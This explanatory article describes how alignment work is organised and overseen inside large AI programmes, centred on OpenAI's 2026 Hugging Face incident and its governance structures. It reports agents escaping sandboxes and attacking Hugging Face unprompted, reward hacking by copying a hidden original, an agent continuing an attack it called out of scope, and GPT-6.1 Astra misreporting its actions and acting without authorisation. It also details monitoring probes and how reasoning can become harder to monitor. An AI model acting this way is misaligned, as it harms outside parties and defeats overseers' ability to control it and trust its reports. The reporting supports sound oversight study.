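# Organisation and secrecy in alignment work inside large AI programmes

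## What alignment work is and who does it

Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and to detect when it does not. Companies build large models by training a network on a very large body of text, then rewarding it for answers and actions that succeed. This work is needed because the resulting behaviour, which programmers do not write line by line, can differ from what they wanted. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September 2026 that developers are in effect growing these systems.

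Alignment staff are the employees whose main job is alignment work. Most of them work in large AI programmes, the companies and state-backed efforts that train the most capable models. According to Axios, every leading laboratory now has a team that tries to work out what its own AI is doing. Some specialists work outside these programmes, at Redwood Research or at METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. Much of what the public knows about the daily work comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which described its procedures at some length after its models attacked another firm in the summer of 2026.

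### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The firm was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools, inside sandboxes, which are isolated computers that were supposed to have no route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents got out on 8 July through a flaw in a shared server for software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised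 message board, and about 700 joined the attack. No one had told them to. Many had been given impossible tasks, and METR judged that they went after Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose model had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the attack a day later, and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

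### What alignment staff do

Much alignment work happens before a model is finished. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text, and alignment staff add material about safe conduct and filter out machine-written text that could teach bad habits. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Sometimes an attempt earns the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case from OpenAI's own records, an agent that had to recreate a software library found a flaw in the test setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a positive reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. To counter this, staff look for faulty tasks among a very large number, repair the graders, and add reward models, which score behaviour automatically and mark down unsafe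 conduct. OpenAI wrote that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had seen. On rereading the records, it also found that cheating had risen over the training runs that led to the July incident.

Staff also test models for unwanted behaviour, including versions that no customer will use. After July OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself. If it holds, the product settings greatly reduce this behaviour, and a test in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Alignment audits search for kinds of misbehaviour that no existing test covers. Evan Hubinger, who leads this kind of stress-testing at OpenAI's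 rival Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing was "starting to get really hard".

Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, the numerical activity between input and output. Researchers at Google DeepMind use it to look for discrepancies between what a model writes about its reasoning and its internal state. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, an October 2026 article in Understanding AI, says that interpretability has so far produced valuable insights but few practical techniques for supervising models. One technique in daily use is the activation probe, a small classifier that flags patterns in a model's internal activity that may indicate a problem. A flag is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't explain what the model was computing.

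OpenAI builds its monitoring on such probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* (October 2026), the probes screen a model's activity and pass on anything that looks suspicious, along with a random 5 per cent of the rest. A second AI model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and tool use. If it finds something, an investigating model reconstructs the sequence of events. Reinforcement learning runs of the most capable models and employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to review. Human staff build these tools and answer the alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), if an alarm indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within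 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI replayed the July attack through the new system. The alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the point at which they had breached Hugging Face in the original attack, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test, since OpenAI had already studied this attack for weeks. A better test came by accident in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a faulty network setting. The system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

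Much of this watching concerns internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reserves the term for the stage at which employees use a model for practical work, and places sandbox tests in an earlier research stage. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* used the term more widely in July, applying it to the models that attacked Hugging Face, which were being tested and were not in use by employees for work. The wider sense is more useful here because an unreleased model can harm outsiders in either stage. The exposure grows once employees start using a model. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the same OpenAI document on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the model may then have access to more of the internet and to the company's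 Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure.

Before a model moves to its next stage, somebody has to write down why that is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a model is safe enough to go ahead. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra drew roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This weakens the first finding, because to the extent that a flag depends on what a model writes while it reasons, a model that writes less gives a monitor less to flag.

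### Misuse, content policy and information security

Large programmes also employ people whose work superficially resembles alignment. Misuse prevention deals with users who want a model's help in doing harm, typically by filtering out dangerous requests. After the attack, Hugging Face's investigators fed the attackers' commands into commercial models for analysis, but filters that could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker blocked the requests. Content policy settles what a model may say to ordinary users, such as whether a chatbot should discuss the dose of a prescription drug. Information security protects the company's own systems and secrets. OpenAI's staff were doing security work when they removed a shared password from their research machines in early July, blocked the weak points in the package server and reported a flaw to its maker.

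In misuse, the harmful intention is the user's, and the model does what the user wants. In July, by contrast, no user wanted an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a 2026 document for regulators, lists both kinds of danger, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as loss of control.

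In practice the jobs overlap. A security engineer investigates how the agents got out and an alignment researcher investigates why training produced agents that tried, but neither can fix the fault alone. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its older categories of safety and security incident, and that responding to it can require alignment, safety, security and training teams to work together.

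### Chain of thought and monitorability

Several of these tasks depend on being able to read a model's reasoning. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and it passes information through a fixed stack of layers to produce each one, which limits how much it can work out in a single step. To work out more, the model writes an intermediate result, takes it back in as input and continues from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to a person jotting down the working of a hard sum. The text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers is called its chain of thought. It is an incomplete but useful record of what happens inside the model, and much of what is known about the July attack comes from it. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on.

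Monitorability is the degree to which people or tools can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing. OpenAI's definition also counts the model's actions. Monitorability depends on the particular model, and design can raise or lower it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, warned that it was fragile and that developers could lose it in several ways. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome may give a model no reason to keep its reasoning legible, especially if developers greatly scale up this training. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions, and training can put some pressure on the text even when the reward does not depend on it directly. A new architecture could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything.

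The warning about architecture soon had a concrete case in Astra, which reportedly uses recurrent depth. In this design, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so the model uses the same layers more than once before it produces a token. If a problem needs 20,000 successive layer-steps, a model with 100 layers must write at least 200 tokens, but only 100 if it runs its layers twice per token. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but recurrent depth still reduces the number of tokens they need. It is also commercially attractive because it lets a smaller model perform like a larger one.

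Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. That answers the charge that Astra reasons entirely out of sight, but it does not show that monitorability was unaffected, and OpenAI's own system card reports a "substantial decrease" in it. Understanding AI points out that more capable models may need to write less, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

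OpenAI tracks the problem partly through controllability, the ability of a model to follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. A high score is worrying because a model that can control its reasoning text can also leave things out of it. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a reassuring 0.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. By September, Astra scored 60.9 per cent, against 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The March figure is not strictly comparable with these because it comes from longer stretches of reasoning, on which models score lower, but the scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are directly comparable, and both models come from the same company.

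The causes of the change are less certain. The study behind the March figures found that reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that reinforcement learning can also raise controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The paper also linked better pretraining and some architecture changes to a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Its researchers call these measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, and still expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) describes a training method that substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative under experimental conditions, but it is unclear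 whether the method would do the same for a model like Astra. How well alignment staff can monitor a model therefore depends on architecture and training choices that other people in the company may make.

### Why the work sits inside the programmes

Outsiders can test the behaviour of any model sold to the public. But OpenAI had never sold the model that did most of the damage in July and did not mean to release it, so only people with access to OpenAI's systems could have examined it beforehand. Finding the cause also required training records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how staff searched chains of thought, actions and final outputs from past runs, millions of them according to the technical report, to trace when the habits of cheating and unauthorised communication had developed. METR has asked for independent investigators to have the same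 access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Alignment work also requires computing power. Help Net Security cites an estimate that monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it covers. METR's short investigation, with three people on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

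Companies can give outsiders access to their internal models and information, and several did in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, with unedited chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes OpenAI's list of what its own researchers work with and selected assessors may now see in part. The list covers model checkpoints (saved stages of a model in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Because all of this belongs to the company, the people best placed to find a fault in a model are usually employees of the company that built it.

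This raises four questions. Who inside a programme can stop a training run or a release, and who can only advise? What pressures are on the staff who must give this advice? What do the programmes hide, and from whom? And what claims about this work do they make to the public, which has few ways to check them?

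## Where alignment teams sit and what they can decide

Alignment staff produce much of the evidence a company uses to decide whether to train or release a model. Whether they also have a decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a training run or release, depends on how the company organises their work.

### Four arrangements

Large programmes use four arrangements, often several at once. The table gives the usual form of each, from which individual companies depart.

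| Arrangement | What it does | Who sets its budget | Whom it reports to | Power over training and release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research team | Pursues its own programme of alignment research | Top management, for the team as a whole | The head of research or the chief executive | Advice |
| Dispersed staff | Do alignment work inside the teams that train models or build products | The head of the host team | The head of the host team | A say in daily training choices, but no formal right to stop a release |
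| Internal reviewer | Checks other teams' tests, methods and safety arguments | Management above the teams under review | The same management, or a safety officer | Usually advice, though a company can make the reviewer's approval compulsory |
| Committee | Weighs the evidence and advises leadership or the board | Leadership or the board, though it mostly relies on other teams' work | The chief executive or the board | Advice, unless it can call on the board to reverse a decision |

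The practical difference between having a separate alignment team and spreading alignment researchers across other teams is who can reassign them. If a researcher belongs to the team that trains the next model, the head of that team can move her to a product task that is behind schedule without asking anyone in safety. A separate team has its own leader, who can object, although top management can still shrink or close the team.

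Reviewers and committees both judge other people's work, but a reviewer has staff who rerun tests, read transcripts and look for flaws in arguments. Committee members usually have other jobs and depend on papers that others prepare, so they are unlikely to discover a bad result if the papers leave it out.

Help Net Security described an alarm procedure at OpenAI that lets the teams on call halt a training run, but only in an emergency. The procedure does not cover whether a finished model should go on sale.

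### OpenAI

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain took the post on an interim basis, and the safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, an executive who also runs research teams. The news came out on 11 July, more than a week before OpenAI linked its own models to the attack on Hugging Face, so the reorganisation was not a response to the attack. In August an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

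The main public text on who decides on a release is an appendix to the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. Under these rules, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the reports on a model. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

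Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and sets the resources for carrying out the framework. Members serve for one year, and leadership can choose whether to reappoint them. The rules deny the group any ability to "filibuster" by withholding its advice, so leadership can decide without waiting for the group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, and it oversees major model releases, according to the company's February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and require information from leadership, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee was at first poorly placed to do this because, according to Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, its original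 members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and several senior employees. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would be the chair. Altman's departure removed an obvious conflict of interest, since the decisions under review are formally the chief executive's.

On paper, OpenAI's chief executive and board have the power to decide on releases, but the Safety Advisory Group does not. The group may have more influence in practice. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, the group's chair at the time, was effectively running all the governance work, including judging which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework, so outsiders could not tell how many of them worked for the executives whose launches they assessed.

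The 2025 rules also cover alignment only in part. They apply when a model develops dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of risk. A poor alignment score does not trigger the rules by itself. It matters once a model reaches High in cybersecurity, because OpenAI then requires safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company.

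OpenAI can meet this requirement by arguing that the model is well aligned, that monitoring would catch harmful actions, or that the model has too few permissions to carry them out. One sound argument may be enough, so a model that fails an alignment test can still pass the review if OpenAI shows that it has contained the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, goes further by also covering loss of control. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level, and to write down why it considers the risk of a deployed model acceptable. However, it describes its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It leaves the division of powers as set out in the 2025 appendix, adding only that the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the purposes of European Union law.

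After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In November 2026 OpenAI described a safety review before each stage of a model's life, overseen by the board's committee. The Safety Advisory Group "may" take part in these reviews. If this means that its participation is optional, some models can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers, without the group's advice.

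### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A case from September 2026 shows how these powers work when a model fails an alignment test shortly before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not.

The people who test a model learn of its failures before anyone else. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers flagged the model's behaviour during internal testing. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tried to use external tools when this could create safety risks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, citing the same newspaper, adds that the model acted without asking the user for authorisation.

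Such results then go to the head of safety systems. Jain said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user. It had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, giving up when a task becomes difficult, but Jain described a trade-off. A model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle may be a deliberate limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had persisted in this way.

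The Safety Advisory Group would normally learn of the problem next. OpenAI had classed the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, so the rule about safeguards against a misaligned model very probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra as well. The 2025 framework also lets other employees learn of the problem by requesting a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

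Several people can delay a release at this point but have no right to stop it. The testers can ask for more time, Jain can decline to support the launch, and the Safety Advisory Group can request further evaluation. These delays last only as long as leadership accepts them. Executives below Altman may have firmer control over training. In August 2026, when OpenAI was tightening security in its research systems, Glaese said that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" for the training runs to meet the new requirements before proceeding with their workloads. She was describing a company policy, so it is unclear from her remark whether she could have imposed it alone.

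Altman, or a person he designates, can overrule everyone named so far, either to release a model that Jain considers unsafe or to hold back one that she considers ready. Only the board can reverse him. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to the press, but did not say who had made it or whether anyone had argued for release. The case therefore shows that poor alignment results can stop a release when leadership accepts them, even days before the company's annual developer conference, but not what would have happened if Jain and Altman had disagreed.

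OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as a product, but according to Asianet Newsable it kept the underlying model and planned to put it through more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI decided separately whether to continue training. After a model reached the live internet in September, the company paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That was three days after OpenAI announced that GPT-6.1 Astra would not go on sale.

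GPT-6 Astra had fared differently at the start of the same month. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was its first at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. The different outcomes make sense because safeguards can keep most users away from a dangerous skill, but filtering users' requests would not stop a model from misreporting its work or exceeding its instructions in ordinary use.

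Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision. On this view, the problem is that a company could choose caution in September and reverse course in October without anyone outside having to agree. An outside authority would need access to the company's test results before it could make such decisions.

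### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has used similar elements but given one safety officer a formal share in the decision. Its Alignment Science team is a research team in its own right, and Evan Hubinger's Alignment Stress-Testing team acts as an internal reviewer. Hubinger announced the stress-testing team in January 2024 and said its task was to find ways in which Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations could fail. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with the stress-testing team's review of the report. Publishing such reviews lets outsiders see where the reviewers disagree with their colleagues, and OpenAI's rules for the Safety Advisory Group do not require it.

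Anthropic's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, give specific powers to a Responsible Scaling Officer. In the May 2025 version, the officer approves training and release decisions that depend on the policy's risk assessments, and oversees whether safety work gets sufficient resources. The officer must also tell the board about any breach that creates a material risk of catastrophe. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a model may go ahead. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives no one below the chief executive an equivalent right to decide, unless he delegates his own.

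This right is useful only to the extent that its holder is independent. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He is senior enough to refuse a launch, but he also helps to lead the research programme whose products he has to judge. The officer's powers described here come from the May 2025 version of the policy, which Anthropic has since revised.

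The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Anthropic described it in September 2023 as a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, who elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic consulted the trust on changes to the rules, but the trustees do not vote on individual models. They can influence a release through the directors they choose, who could replace a chief executive who ignored serious risks.

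Google DeepMind has both a research group and review councils. In August 2024, its staff working on safety and alignment for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) described their group as having two main branches. One studies alignment, including interpretability and ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. The other works on frontier safety, including testing models for dangerous capabilities.

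Google DeepMind described its two councils in April 2025. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired at the time by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability may be generally released only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" has found its safety case adequate. The framework names both councils among the bodies that may approve plans for such models. A council can therefore have the power to decide as well as advise, but the framework does not specify which one decides on a given release.

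### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Much less is public about other large developers. Meta has published a framework for severe risks, and OpenAI drew on it in part when writing the criteria for its own framework. This shows that Meta has thought about which dangers to track, but it doesn't show who inside the company could stop a release because of them.

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked companies whether independent organisations had tested a recent model for dangerous capabilities before its release. xAI said it had commissioned no such tests. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, said yes but preferred not to name the testers, which makes its answer hard to check. Neither answer shows where alignment staff sit. But without outside tests, only xAI's own staff could have found a fault before release, and the only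 check was whatever authority they had.

### Superalignment and Preparedness: two separate teams at OpenAI

OpenAI has twice set up a prominent separate team for severe risks and later moved the work elsewhere. The better known of the two, Superalignment, began in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. OpenAI gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The team's research was for future models, separate from the safety work on products already on sale.

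OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the researcher William Saunders resigned in February 2024, and OpenAI reportedly dismissed two others, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's priorities and that his team had been short of computing power, though OpenAI had promised it a share. On 17 May OpenAI said that it was closing the team and "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, led alignment work until he left for Anthropic in August. OpenAI's later Mission Alignment team was not a successor, despite its name.

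The Superalignment case is suggestive, but it is not a clean test of whether a separate team works. The team had the senior leaders, long-term mandate and promised budget that such a team is supposed to have, but none of these bound the executives who had granted them. However, its troubles also followed the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever had taken part. Transformer counted eight departures by people known for concern about AI safety, not all of them from Superalignment. The loss of trust went beyond one team, and a dispersed group might have lost the same people.

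The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a beta released in December 2023, gave a separate Preparedness team the task of tracking, evaluating and forecasting catastrophic risks from new models and helping to protect against them. The team focused on what the models could do, while others handled the question of whether the models were aligned with their developers' intentions. It sent its findings and recommended safeguards to the new Safety Advisory Group, which advised on them (OpenAI, 2023). The team also ran safety drills and helped to arrange outside audits.

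Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. In spring 2025 Quiñonero Candela stepped down and became, by his own description, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change in leadership when it happened.

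By then OpenAI had already begun to spread preparedness work across several teams. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that each team covered an area such as capabilities, evaluations or safeguards, and that all governance had moved to the Safety Advisory Group. That month's framework also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. Either OpenAI had rebuilt the team in the meantime or it had kept the post without the team.

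The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether a group divided in this way is still a team. In its statement, OpenAI named three subjects and said their leaders report to Jain, but it did not mention an overall head of preparedness.

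Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain, to whom the subject leaders report, might have it, as might the Safety Advisory Group, but both depend on what the separate teams tell them. In 2025, before the latest change, a former employee told Obsolete that details of OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether anyone had done it. This is one anonymous person's experience, but the later division by subject creates more places for such gaps to arise.

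### Separate teams or dispersed staff

The main argument for a separate team is independence. Someone who finds a fault in a model should not work for the person whose launch it will delay, because that person would also decide on her promotion and next project. A separate budget also protects research that helps no current product, such as Superalignment's work on systems that did not yet exist. And a team that sees every model and every kind of test is more likely to notice a pattern that crosses subjects, such as the July attack's combination of skill at hacking, a habit of cheating on tasks and weak isolation of the test computers.

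An alignment team that is separate from the training teams still depends on the executives who fund it. They can cut its resources or disband it, as OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. The team may also have little influence while it exists. If it studies finished models, it finds faults after the training run, when they are harder to correct. Other teams can also welcome its papers without changing their own work.

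OpenAI's leaders have argued for dispersing alignment staff to integrate their work with research. They gave this reason for closing Superalignment in 2024, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued for integration again when the safety teams moved under Glaese in July 2026. Much alignment work supports their argument. To repair a faulty grader or remove bad examples from training data, a researcher needs access to the run and the trust of the people who manage it. Likewise, an objection to a new architecture that would hide a model's reasoning is of little use once the company has built the model. In these cases, a colleague who works with the team during development can achieve more than a reviewer who can veto the finished model.

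The objection is that influence of this kind depends on the host team's goodwill. When a deadline approaches, the same manager weighs the safety work against the launch, and if she settles a disagreement within her team, nobody above her may hear about it. Putting one executive in charge of both research and safety moves this problem up a level. Glaese can order a training team to wait, which a separate head of safety might not be able to do. But if she decides against the safety staff, the chief executive may hear only her conclusion, whereas two executives of equal rank would have to bring their disagreement to him.

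The events of 2026 do not settle whether integration works better. The faults in training and security that made the July attack possible date from before the reorganisation, when safety had its own head outside Glaese's command. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests after the reorganisation, and OpenAI shelved it. Taken alone, these two facts favour integration, but the press and the US Senate were examining OpenAI's earlier failures at the time, so a release would have been hard to defend under almost any structure. A better test would be whether OpenAI holds back a model with similar faults when it is under less scrutiny.

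A company can place most alignment staff with the teams that train models and keep a smaller group of reviewers outside them, as the example of Anthropic's stress-testing team suggests. The reviewers then need access to the same models and records as the staff they check, and some of the same computing power, which makes the arrangement expensive. They also need a way to reach someone who has the authority to decide and does not run the training. At OpenAI, under the 2025 rules, they go through the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, and beyond him only to the board.

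## Pressures on alignment staff

Staff who can only advise have to persuade someone who can decide. To do that, they need time and computing power to test a model, and enough job security to report a bad result. Release deadlines, competition for computing power, pay tied to the company's value, dependence on the employer and fear of a less careful rival can each make this harder. The public evidence is strongest for computing power and weakest for pay.

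### Release deadlines

Much safety testing comes near the end of a model's development. If training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time. They may then run fewer tests, test an earlier version of the model, or report results that nobody has checked, even if no manager has told them to lower their standards.

The most specific example comes from a lawsuit that Florida filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the May 2024 launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before a Google release, and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. According to the suit, when safety staff asked for more time, "Altman personally overruled them", as quoted in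 Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

Reports allege that people skipped safety steps in 2023. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* relays a 2025 article in The Atlantic based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. The article describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board removed him in November 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* reported in April 2026 on Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman for the New Yorker. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary, board members discovered that Altman had told them safety panels had approved features of GPT-4 when they had not. The summary also says that Microsoft had released an early version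 of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. These accounts are second-hand and contain little about the testers.

OpenAI defends releasing models early on safety grounds. Under what it calls iterative deployment, the company puts a model into use, learns from what goes wrong and improves its safeguards. Altman and Jakub Pachocki have also argued that broad access lets society build up its defences. They compared this with how better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On this view, delaying a release also carries a safety risk, because everyone learns later.

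### David Robinson's account

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 because he no longer accepted that reasoning. He explained his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October, in an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Robinson had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In three and a half years he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches, an average of one every three and a half months. He was also lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, who quotes the essay at length.

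Robinson criticised the culture of the whole company, which he described as one of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", and argued that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Trial and error is tolerable while the errors are small, but Robinson argued that autonomous agents make them large. He asked readers to picture agents behaving like ransomware gangs that never sleep and locking up hospitals, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

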